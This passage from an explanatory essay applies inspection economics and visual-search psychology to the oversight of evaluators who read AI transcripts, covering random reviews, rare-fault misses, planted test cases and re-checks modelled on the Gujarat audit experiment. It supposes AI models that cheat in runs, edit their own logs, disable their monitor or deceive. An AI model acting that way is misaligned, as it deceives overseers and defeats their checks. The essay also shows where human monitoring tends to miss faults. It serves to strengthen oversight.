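When both purposes matter, the best policy may be a mixture. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool from which he draws at a constant rate. With the same numbers, a six-month holiday would require him to inspect about 21% of firms when it ends. The average gap between inspections would shrink only from 3.2 years to 3.1, so he would avoid the least informative visits while inspecting only slightly more often. A one-year holiday would require him to inspect 57% of firms when it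 ends and would shorten the average gap to 2.4 years.

Random inspections are more attractive when effort is costly for the firm, when inspections are expensive, or when quality changes so fast that the firm can tidy up just before a visit. Fixed dates suit cheap inspections and people who would mostly do good work anyway. A reviewer might therefore check at random whether an evaluator reads her transcripts properly, since she could start doing so the day before a scheduled check. He could schedule a test of whether she recognises new ways of cheating, because she can't learn that overnight and he needs the result to assign her work.

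Fixed dates may also help when a regulator relies on people to report their own lapses. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that such a regulator gets the most compliance by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while the other party admits to a problem. An evaluator who has fallen behind could then say so and get time to catch up.

### Exempting people who have just been reviewed

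Leaving people alone for a while after a review can do more harm when their work is reading transcripts than it does in the model above. Reviewers may want to give people this break because it seems fair and spreads the burden. In the model, it does little harm because a firm that neglects quality during the break will probably still have low quality afterwards. But if an evaluator skims transcripts in April and reads carefully in September, a review of her September work won't detect the skimming.

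Suppose ten evaluators each produce one file a month. Each month, a reviewer checks one person's latest file, and he checks nobody twice until he has checked all ten. In the first month, everyone has a 10% chance of review. By the sixth, five people know they are safe and the other five have a 20% chance each. In the tenth month, the last evaluator knows the reviewer will check his file. Over the ten months, evaluators produce 45 of the 100 files knowing that nobody will check them.

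If their threshold were 10%, drawing from all ten people each month would have led to careful work on all 100 files, and the exemption would have cut that to 55. If it were 20%, none of the files would have been done carefully under that draw, but 15 would have been under the exemption, all by people still waiting to be drawn in the last five months. The exemption would then have worked like Lazear's named group, although the reviewer didn't intend that.

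A reviewer can give evaluators a break from visits without exempting their work from review. If he draws at random from everything an evaluator has written since his last visit, she has to write her April file carefully even if he won't come before September. She could even know the date of his visit, as long as she has to lock each file when she finishes it, because she still wouldn't know which file he will open.

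### What random selection ignores

A random draw gives every file the same chance of being picked, even if the reviewer has good reason to suspect some of them. Suppose 20 of the 100 files each have a 40% chance of containing a serious fault and the other 80 each have a 5% chance. A reviewer who recognises every fault will find an average of 1.2 faulty files if he re-reads ten at random, and four if he takes all ten from the suspicious group.

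*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) gives an example from New York, where landlords illegally divide homes into smaller units that can become fire traps. When inspectors followed up the complaints that seemed most serious to them, 13% of visits found conditions bad enough to order people out. After the city combined its records to predict violations, the figure rose above 70%. The increase shows that inspectors wasted fewer visits, but not how many dangerous buildings they missed or whether landlords behaved better.

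Che and colleagues' model shows how such predictions can fail. The risk of violations switches unobserved between high and low, and violations occur only when it is high. An inspector who catches one therefore knows that the risk is high, while one who looks and finds nothing becomes more confident that it is low. If he doesn't look, he learns nothing new, and his old findings gradually become less informative about the current risk.

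An inspector who uses these data only to decide whether a visit is worthwhile today does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data. This is surprising, since a prediction that a place is safe should at least save him a visit. But he has fresh data only about places he inspects, and he inspects only while the expected benefit covers the cost. The data never make him confident enough that a place is safe for skipping it to be a clear saving. Once he reaches the point where a visit barely pays, he cuts back and stops learning. (If violations also come to light in other ways, such as through whistleblowers, he can learn about places he doesn't inspect, and using the data may then be worthwhile.)

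Under the best policy in the model, the inspector also considers what he will learn from a visit. He keeps checking places that look safe, only less often, in case they have changed. Likewise, a reviewer of AI evaluators would keep opening some files from a team with a spotless record. A new AI model may cheat in ways the team doesn't recognise, and the reviewer won't find this out from old reviews.

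Risk-based selection and deterrence compete for the same reviews. With 25 reviews and a threshold of 0.2, the reviewer needs 20 for a random draw that protects all 100 files, and can use the other five on files he suspects are faulty. If he used all 25 on the 20 suspicious files and five others, and people could guess this, those responsible for the remaining 75 would skim. With only 12 reviews he can't protect every file, so he loses less by concentrating on the suspicious ones.

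### Conditions for a random draw to work

These calculations assume that a bad review harms the evaluator. If she lost 50 hours from exposure instead of the 400 assumed earlier, even certain review wouldn't deter her. Varas and colleagues rely on reputation instead of fines, noting that auditors rarely pay fines to the PCAOB and that the leading firms often regard them as immaterial. Reputation deters only if clients or the public see the results. A private reviewer who can't impose a penalty could still learn from his reviews, but he shouldn't expect them to deter anyone.

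Evaluators also need to know how likely a review is. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of checking each file and an evaluator writes five files a year, she has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of hearing nothing from him all year. She may conclude that he has stopped, so he should publish how many reviews he carries out. But when reviews are frequent and follow a fixed pattern, people learn the pattern. In an experiment on fish vendors, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) found that hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable monitoring as under any other combination.

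A harder problem is that the reviewer may not keep his promise to review. If the threat of review makes everyone careful, he finds nothing, and he or whoever pays him may decide to stop the reviews. Evaluators can foresee this. Suppose a review takes him two hours, and he loses 20 hours whenever he misses a skimmed file. He has a reason to review only if at least 10% of files are skimmed. In the simplest version of Che and colleagues' model, carelessness settles at exactly this level.

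Harsher penalties don't help in that situation. If the penalty doubles, half the chance of review is enough to deter evaluators, so the reviewer checks half as often and evaluators still skim 10% of files. A reviewer who also wants information is more credible, because he has a reason to keep looking even when he expects to find little. In the model, evaluators skim less when they face such a reviewer, and harsher penalties then reduce skimming further.

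Others can easily check whether a reviewer kept to a fixed date, but not whether he gave a file a 20% chance of review. Varas and colleagues suggest that someone who monitors many people can promise to inspect a set fraction of them each period. A reviewer could also number the files and let a public lottery pick them, so that he can't quietly skip the tedious ones.

Finally, the draw must stay secret. If evaluators learned before starting work which 25 of their 100 files the reviewer had picked, they would be careful with only those 25. As KPMG's case suggested, a leak does less damage once evaluators have locked their files. If the reviewer waits until then to make the draw, there is no list to leak beforehand.

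A reviewer's past findings may still reveal which files he will choose. In Che and colleagues' model, the advantage of learning from data disappears if the people under review see the same data, because they can work out where the reviewer expects trouble and adjust. This is a problem for a reviewer who publishes his findings to give evaluators a reputation to protect, because the more closely he follows those findings when choosing files, the more easily evaluators can predict his choices.

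## Attention when faults are rare

Random draws, announced groups and stiffer penalties all work by giving evaluators a reason to be careful. But even an evaluator who badly wants to catch every fault will miss some. Psychologists have found that people who keep watch for a long time detect fewer signals as time passes, and that people who search for something rare miss a larger share of it than if it were common. A long, dull job usually involves both problems, but their remedies differ.

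### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why in 1943. He had people spend over two hours watching a clock-like device whose hand occasionally took a double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive throughout.

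*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed Mackworth's work. Mackworth found that detection clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, people who got a 30-second interruption every five minutes declined much less than people who watched without interruption. Mackworth's result suggests giving a tired evaluator a break before urging her to pay more attention. It doesn't prove that a penalty would fail too, because urging is a weak form of pressure and nothing happens to someone who ignores it.

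Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from background, more reluctant to report a signal they aren't sure of, or more likely to stop looking for a while. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found poorer discrimination between signals and background in most of them. Critics reply that people in these experiments raise hardly any false alarms. If they become more reluctant to report anything, their false alarms can hardly fall, so only their correct detections drop, and the usual statistics make this reluctance look like poorer discrimination. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it goes too far to reject every finding of poorer discrimination, and they expect no single explanation to cover all cases.

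People tend to start a watch expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. This may explain some of the decline. An evaluator who starts out expecting frequent misconduct in transcripts may make the same adjustment within a few hours.

In most watch-keeping experiments, the signal appears only briefly. Transcripts and X-rays stay on the screen until the reader moves on, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats reading X-rays as a different kind of task for this reason. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over a watch if signals stay in view. The decline should therefore matter most to someone who monitors an AI agent live and has a few seconds to stop a dangerous command. Someone reading finished transcripts can reread a page if she notices that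 she didn't take it in properly.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if the targets stay in view. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about four times that share when 1% did. In a second experiment, people missed 11% of targets when targets appeared in 44% of pictures, 25% when targets appeared in 10%, and 52% when targets appeared in 1%. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

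How well people detect a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how often they find anything at all. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An evaluator who sees a model copy answers in every tenth transcript might become good at catching that and still miss the one run in which the model edits its own logs.

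Experienced people also miss more faults when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer would remain rare. The hospital's radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers than six radiologists who later read the 100 cases as a single set, where half showed cancer. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained baggage screeners also miss rare targets.

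The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Similarly, an evaluator would probably notice a model announcing its plan to cheat, even if this rarely happened. All of this evidence concerns pictures, which people judge in seconds. Reading a transcript takes much longer, and misconduct can take many forms, so the experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

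### Why people miss them

Kunar, Rich and Wolfe list three explanations for the effect. People may stop searching too soon, demand more evidence before they say yes, or press the usual "nothing here" button out of habit.

Habit is the easiest of these to fix, because people often realise their mistake at once. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, notes that later studies found little benefit from allowing corrections when the search was difficult. An undo button would be easy to add to an evaluator's software, but it would only help with faults she had already noticed.

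People answer "nothing here" faster when targets are rare, which fits the idea that they miss targets because they stop searching too soon. However, making them wait before answering doesn't eliminate the extra misses. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* reprints the abstract of another experiment, in which 98% of the pictures contained a target. People raised more false alarms but didn't answer "yes" any faster. This suggests that they had changed how much evidence they required, and that haste alone can't explain the errors.

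Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, makes this idea precise. Each item gives the searcher some degree of suspicion, and she flags the item if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Suppose her suspicion follows a bell curve for each type of item, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for clean items and 3.45 for faulty ones. With a threshold of 1.9, she flags 2.9% of clean items and misses 6% of faulty ones. If she raises the threshold to 3.0, she flags only 0.1% of clean items but misses 33% of faulty ones.

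These invented thresholds come close to Miyazaki's results for students who searched pictures for tools. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the students raised false alarms on 2.7% of the pictures without one and missed 6.3% of the tools. When only 2% contained a tool, they raised false alarms on 0.13% and missed 33.4%. The students could tell tools from clutter almost equally well in both cases, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting a tool when tools were rare.

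Now suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain a fault, and her judgments follow the same curves:

| Threshold | Faults missed | Clean transcripts flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.6 | 28 | 29 |
| 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

With the higher threshold she makes far fewer mistakes overall, which may be why people drift towards it, but she misses 2.7 more faults. To catch those, she would have to flag about 27 more clean transcripts, or ten for every extra fault. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes to clear, that adds nine hours of work. The higher threshold is most harmful when a single transcript matters. If only one of the 1,000 shows the model disabling its monitor, there is a one-in-three chance that she will miss it and report finding no such case.

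Where she should set the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of transcripts that are faulty. To keep the average cost as low as possible, she should flag a transcript when the evidence in it is at least

((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a faulty transcript as from a clean one. With 10 faults in 1,000, the first factor is 99. If both mistakes cost the same, she should flag only transcripts whose evidence is 99 times as likely under a fault. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the two factors cancel out, and she should flag any transcript that looks even slightly more like a faulty one than a clean one. Her manager could therefore help by telling her how many false alarms the team is willing to clear.

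Rarity can also make people looser about what counts as a fault. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compares the tendency to miss rare targets with the tendency to widen a category as clear examples of it become scarce. "Deceptive" is a vaguer category than "hammer", so it may be easier to widen. An evaluator who has seen no serious deception for a month might begin to flag harmless exaggeration, which would raise her count of faults even though the model had not become worse.

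### Remedies

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed. Researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, but this neither made them search more thoroughly nor reduced the effect. Showing people half of the picture at a time didn't help either.

The effect disappeared when researchers asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. But this question makes people pick an item every time, and the effect returned when other researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was the target. A variation might suit transcripts. An evaluator with 1,000 transcripts, ten of them faulty, could pick the most suspicious one from each group of ten and pass it to a colleague. If the faults fell in different groups and she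 picked them all, the colleague would receive 100 transcripts, one in ten of them faulty, so faults would be much less rare for him than for her. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the colleague would never see any fault she didn't pick.

Short bursts of common targets work better. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tested seven changes in 2007, and only this one increased the detection of rare targets. Miyazaki writes that people first did 40 searches with common targets and were told after each answer whether it was right. They then did 200 searches with rare targets and no feedback, and missed fewer targets than usual. They also raised more false alarms, which would be expected if the burst had lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

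Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering such searches through the normal work helps. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 searches with feedback reduced misses by about the same amount whether the searches came in one block or were spread throughout as planted targets.

The researchers then had students look for two targets, a T and an O, and varied which of them they planted. Students got better at finding a target the more often it was planted. When only one of the two was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students favoured shapes resembling the most often planted target in their first dozen or so glances. They didn't look at more items after the researchers added planted targets.

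In the fourth experiment, planting targets raised the share of targets that 81 students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, a modest gain given that one display in four was a plant. The improvement didn't differ significantly between students who got feedback on planted targets and students who couldn't tell them from real ones. Planting therefore seems to work mainly by making targets feel more common, so it can help people who don't know they're being tested. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because students who received it found more targets overall. But this gap was about as large in displays without plants, so it's only weak evidence that feedback helped.

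Adding a second evaluator may also help, depending on how often both miss the same faults. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite evidence that misses in a simple letter search are largely random, so someone who overlooks a target may see it on a second look. If two evaluators each miss 33% of faults at random, both will miss only 11%. But some targets are consistently hard to see. In one condition of *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target on both viewings in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. Similarly, if neither evaluator knows about a new way of cheating, both will miss it.

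Planting test cases also isn't clearly better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't make screening more sensitive than having two people read each case. A second reader doubles the hours but can catch kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

### Threat images in baggage screening

Airports have the most experience with planted test items. Many countries require threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system displays a message that the threat was fake. If her monthly score falls below a standard, she has to attend more training.

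Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection rates rose in airports that used the system compared with those that didn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. These results are encouraging, but airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways. The screeners also knew that their scores counted, so they may have been responding to the possibility of retraining as well as to seeing more threats. Governments classify the performance data, so outsiders can't easily separate these explanations.

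Projected images only make threats feel more common if they look real. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide from a British centre for security research, warns that making them look real may not yet be possible. If fakes have blurred edges, a screener can score well by looking for those edges instead of for threats. The guide also reports that showing several images in short bursts, spaced further apart, works just as well as scattering them.

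The other danger is that screeners learn to find only the kinds of threat the system plants. If the T and O experiment is any guide, planting many images of guns may not help screeners detect an unusual explosive. Becker and colleagues doubt that airports could plant the full range of threats often enough. They leave open whether a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might improve attention to weapons in general, which their experiment with simple letters couldn't test.

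Someone who plants faults among transcripts would face both problems. To make faults appear in 10% of what an evaluator reads, he would have to add 100 faulty transcripts to the 1,000, since 110 of 1,100 would then contain a fault. Writing 100 convincing cases would take a long time, so he would be tempted to copy a few old ones with small changes. The evaluator might soon recognise them by their style. Even if she didn't, she would be practising on old kinds of misconduct. He could instead use genuine transcripts in which earlier evaluators found faults, and add new kinds of fault as evaluators discover them. A small number of plants would be enough to measure how much she misses, but probably not enough to make faults feel common.

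### People who check AI output

Much of an evaluator's reading resembles overseeing automated decisions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 82 student test answers that an AI model had graded. The experts worked in four groups of three and had 20 minutes to look for mistakes, or about 15 seconds per answer if they checked them all.

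Many tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn what kinds of mistake the model tended to make, or to focus on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better software, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors. People who look only for known weaknesses may also miss other errors, like the students who found Ts and overlooked Os.

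Faas and colleagues draw on an account by Sterz and others of what effective oversight requires. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, good intentions, and control over their own conduct, which an exhausted person may lack. An employer who responds to every missed error by questioning the overseer's intentions will overlook the other three requirements.

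The low-prevalence effect also implies that people may become worse at checking an AI system as it improves. Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. If its overseer misses 25% of errors at that rate, as people did in Wolfe and colleagues' second experiment, 25 errors reach students. A better model gets only 10 wrong, but the overseer now misses 52% of them, so about five reach students. Students are still better off, but the number of errors that reach them falls only to about a fifth, while the number the model makes falls to a tenth. Someone who assumed that the miss rate stayed at 25% would expect two or three errors to reach students, about half the actual number.

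An evaluator can make faults common again in what she reads by having another model flag suspicious transcripts first, as Anthropic's safety team did. If the model flags 50 of the 1,000 transcripts and those 50 contain nine of the ten faults, she finds a fault in almost one in five of the transcripts she reads. The tenth fault is among the 950 she doesn't read, so she should mix some unflagged transcripts in with the flagged ones, without marking which are which.

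### What accountability can repair

Miyazaki's experiment tested directly whether being watched offsets rarity. Each student searched for tools in two sessions. In one of them, two cameras filmed the student, who had heard that a stranger would later analyse the recording. Miyazaki analysed the results of 97 students:

| Pictures with a tool | Missed when not filmed | Missed when filmed |
|---|---|---|
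| 50% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| 2% | 33.4% | 30.7% |

Filming reduced misses slightly (p = 0.047). Without cameras, students' miss rate was 27 percentage points higher when tools were rare than when they were common, and filming removed fewer than three of those points. It mostly lowered students' threshold for reporting a tool and had no significant effect on how well they could tell tools from other objects. *Increasing Visual Search Accuracy by Being Watched* found the same pattern in people who believed someone was watching them, and they also searched more slowly.

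Nobody was going to penalise the students for what the recording showed. An evaluator who could lose 400 hours over a bad review might lower her threshold much further. Rewards can also shift what people look for. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some targets were worth more than others, although a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward. A review that penalises misses heavily may therefore recover some of the faults that an evaluator noticed but let pass. It also leads to more false alarms, as with the manager who holds an evaluator responsible for everything she misses.

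Accountability helps much less when an evaluator never noticed the fault. It doesn't teach her what a new kind of cheating looks like, and being told to try harder was not what made Mackworth's volunteers recover. Worry about a review may even take up attention, if Bhaskar is right about why inspected students ignored warnings. Accountability could help indirectly if the reviewer asks about working conditions as well as results. An evaluator who has to explain why she read 300 transcripts without a break has a reason to take breaks, and her manager has a reason to allow them.

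Inattention also makes it harder to deter carelessness, because a reviewer who penalises missed plants will penalise some careful readers too. Suppose a careful reader misses a planted fault 33% of the time and a skimmer misses it 60% of the time. With the earlier figures of 40 hours saved and 400 lost, the reviewer has to test at least 37% of batches (40 / (0.27 × 400)) to make careful work worthwhile. If breaks, practice with feedback and a more lenient threshold cut the careful reader's misses to 10% while the skimmer's stayed at 60%, the reviewer would need to test only 20% of batches and would penalise far fewer careful readers.

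## Making auditors answerable: re-checks, pay and rotation

Breaks and practice help evaluators who want to find faults. But an auditor may find a fault and leave it out of her report because the company she audits is her customer and doesn't want it disclosed. An experiment in India tested whether auditors report more truthfully when someone other than the company picks them, pays them and repeats part of their work.

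### Auditors hired by the polluter

In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. A private audit firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and sends its report to the plant and the regulator. Normally the plant chooses the firm and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors therefore probably skipped measurements and made up the readings.

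The rules allowed the regulator to decertify an auditor for a false report and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely looked at them, so the chance of exposure in the threshold calculation was close to zero, even though *L* was large.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for 233 of 473 plants, which they picked at random.

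| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

For the re-checks, staff from engineering colleges visited the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that 20% of readings would be re-checked, but not which ones. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

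Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particulates, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. That range is convenient for an invented reading because the plant passes and the result isn't suspiciously low.

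Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The reforms cut that gap by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants in the reformed one, so the reforms did more than attract honest auditors. Incompetence can't be the main explanation for the false reports, because the same firms did better under the reformed system. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings directly with re-checks, the improvement was somewhat smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.12), but they had far fewer readings for that comparison.

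About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator imposed penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants apparently cleaned up where a truthful report would lead to a penalty. A truthful report on an AI model may likewise change little if everyone knows the developer will release the model anyway.

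### Which reform made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can simply keep the money. If she is re-checked but the plant still chooses its auditor, she can still win work by being known as lenient. And if she is assigned at random but paid only 24,000 rupees, she may not be able to afford the measurements. The experiment therefore doesn't show that re-checking 20% of an AI auditor's tests would remove 80% of her false reports if the developer still chose and paid her.

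Only the bonus started later than the rest of the reform. During the first year, reported pollution in the reformed system fell from season to season, presumably because plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to this trend, with no similar jump under the usual system. Auditors may have started reporting high readings more honestly once they were paid for accuracy.

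But every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so the jump could have other causes. The researchers had also drawn new assignments for the year and had just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored for accuracy, and that feedback alone might have helped. The colleges hadn't re-checked any plants under the usual system in the first year, so this analysis relied on the pollution that auditors reported and couldn't measure accuracy directly.

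The first-year results suggest the bonus wasn't essential. Auditors in the reformed system reported more pollution starting in the first season, even though nobody had announced any consequence for doing badly on a re-check. They may have feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme.

There is also tentative evidence that re-checks made auditors report more accurately. After the colleges made surprise visits to plants under the usual system, auditors who had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants in that system, apparently because they realised that someone might re-check them there too.

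### How many tests to repeat

Suppose an AI auditor reports results for 2,000 tests but skipped 10% of them and invented their results. A re-checker repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, and recognises any invented result among them. The chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so he has about an 88% chance of catching at least one invented result. If the auditor skips a share *s* of her tests and he repeats *n* of them, that chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

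| Share of tests skipped | 10 repeated | 20 repeated | 50 repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of exposing an omission, he must repeat roughly 3/*s* tests, where *s* is the share she skipped. That is about 30 tests if she skipped 10% and 300 if she skipped 1%. The total number of tests hardly matters. If she skipped the same share, 20 repeats are about equally likely to expose her whether she reported 200 tests or 2,000, though they are a tenth of the work in the first case and a hundredth in the second. Re-checks can therefore catch widespread skipping in a large evaluation with relatively little work, but they are unlikely to catch one crucial omission, since 20 repeats have only a 1% chance of including a particular test out of 2,000.

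The same calculation shows why audit teams in Gujarat had reason to fear a 20% re-check rate. A team could take on at most 15 plants a year, with three visits to each, or 45 visits in all. If the colleges re-checked nine of those visits and the team had falsified 30% of the 45, there was a 96% chance (1 − 0.7⁹) that at least one re-check fell on a falsified visit.

Some invented results will look plausible enough to pass. If the re-checker recognises only half of those he repeats, 20 repeats have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching an auditor who skips 10% of her tests. Even if he recognises every omission, he has to allow for accidents. Suppose a careful auditor loses 1% of her tests to software crashes without noticing. If one omission is enough for a penalty, 20 repeats will get her penalised 18% of the time. Requiring two omissions cuts her risk to under 2%, but it also cuts the chance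 of catching the auditor who skips 10% from 88% to 61%. Repeating 40 tests and requiring two omissions raises that chance to 92%, with a 6% risk of penalising the careful auditor.

Someone re-checking an audit of an AI model must also decide whether to run the model again or re-read the auditor's saved transcripts. Suppose an auditor reports that a model cheated in 15% of its runs. In another 50 runs, the re-checker should expect seven or eight cases of cheating, but anywhere from three to 12 would be unremarkable because a model doesn't behave identically each time. Re-reading the transcripts avoids this variation but won't reveal runs that the auditor deleted. The colleges that did the re-checks in Gujarat faced similar variation, since a plant's emissions can change in ten days. The bonus formula averaged the differences between auditors' readings and the re-checks, so chance variation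 tended to cancel out but consistent under-reporting did not.

### Familiar auditors and new ones

Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant was one of several safeguards that failed to keep auditors honest under the usual system. One reason may be that rotation still lets plants choose their auditors, so an auditor who has to give up one plant can use her reputation for leniency to win another.

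People can also lose their impartiality even when they aren't thinking about future work. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment became much more truthful under different rules, but random assignment also broke up existing relationships, so we can't tell from the experiment whether better incentives would overcome a close relationship.

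Rotation creates extra work because each new auditor has to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning this takes a lot of effort, as it does with a company's books. Three former chairmen of the SEC supported mandatory rotation of financial auditors before the US reforms of 2002, but the law didn't require it.

Suppose an AI evaluator works 240 hours a year and needs 60 hours to learn a developer's logging tools. Learning the tools takes a quarter of the total time if a new person takes over every year, but only about 8% if each person stays for three years. An evaluator with only a few days, as SecureBio had with Astra, might never finish learning them. Experience also helps an evaluator notice when something is missing, such as a type of log that the developer used to provide.

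A new evaluator, on the other hand, may question a habit of the model's that her predecessor had stopped finding odd. One way to get this fresh view without losing experience would be to keep the evaluator and rotate the person who re-checks her work. Re-checkers repeat only selected tests, so a new one has less to learn, and the evaluator has less time to work out what each one likes to see. The developer shouldn't control when anyone is rotated, because it could use the rule to get rid of an evaluator who finds too many problems.

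### Who checks the re-checker

Re-checkers can also be careless or agree to overlook problems. Duflo and colleagues warn that the improvement in Gujarat might have faded over a longer period if the colleges had begun colluding with the auditors. Anyone hired to check the re-checkers would need checking too.

Careless re-checking is hardest to detect when auditors do good work. If 99% of an auditor's files are sound, a re-checker who approves everything without opening a file will be right 99% of the time. Paying re-checkers for each fault they find doesn't solve this, because there are few faults to find and they may start inventing them.

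Rahman (2012), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, proposes that the person in charge sometimes change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. In an AI evaluation, an institute could occasionally ask an evaluator to plant a lapse in a file, for example by marking a transcript of obvious cheating as clean. The re-checker knows that such lapses exist but not where they are. If he approves the file, the institute knows that he missed the lapse, and nobody has to repeat his work to find out.

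Suppose an auditor saves ten hours by approving a file unread but loses 200 hours if he approves one in which the institute has planted a lapse. If careful reading always reveals the lapse, the institute must plant one in at least 5% of files (10 / 200) to make reading worthwhile for him. It must also penalise false accusations, or he could pass every test by reporting a lapse in every file.

Unlike airports' threat images, the planted lapse tests someone who checks other people's checking. It removes the need for yet another layer of checkers only if the institute can be trusted. Someone there has to keep the lapses' locations secret and want to know whether the re-checker finds them. To make favouritism harder, the institute could deposit a sealed list of the lapses with a third party beforehand. It also has to correct every lapse before the evaluator's report goes out, in case the re-checker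 misses one.

Duflo and colleagues regard ordinary re-checks as a good substitute for Rahman's method in their setting, because pollution already varies at random. An auditor can't reliably guess what a re-check will find, so she has to measure. When nearly all transcripts are clean, they vary less, and an auditor who guesses "clean" will usually be right. Deliberate lapses are then more useful.

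### Fewer deficiencies at the largest accounting firms

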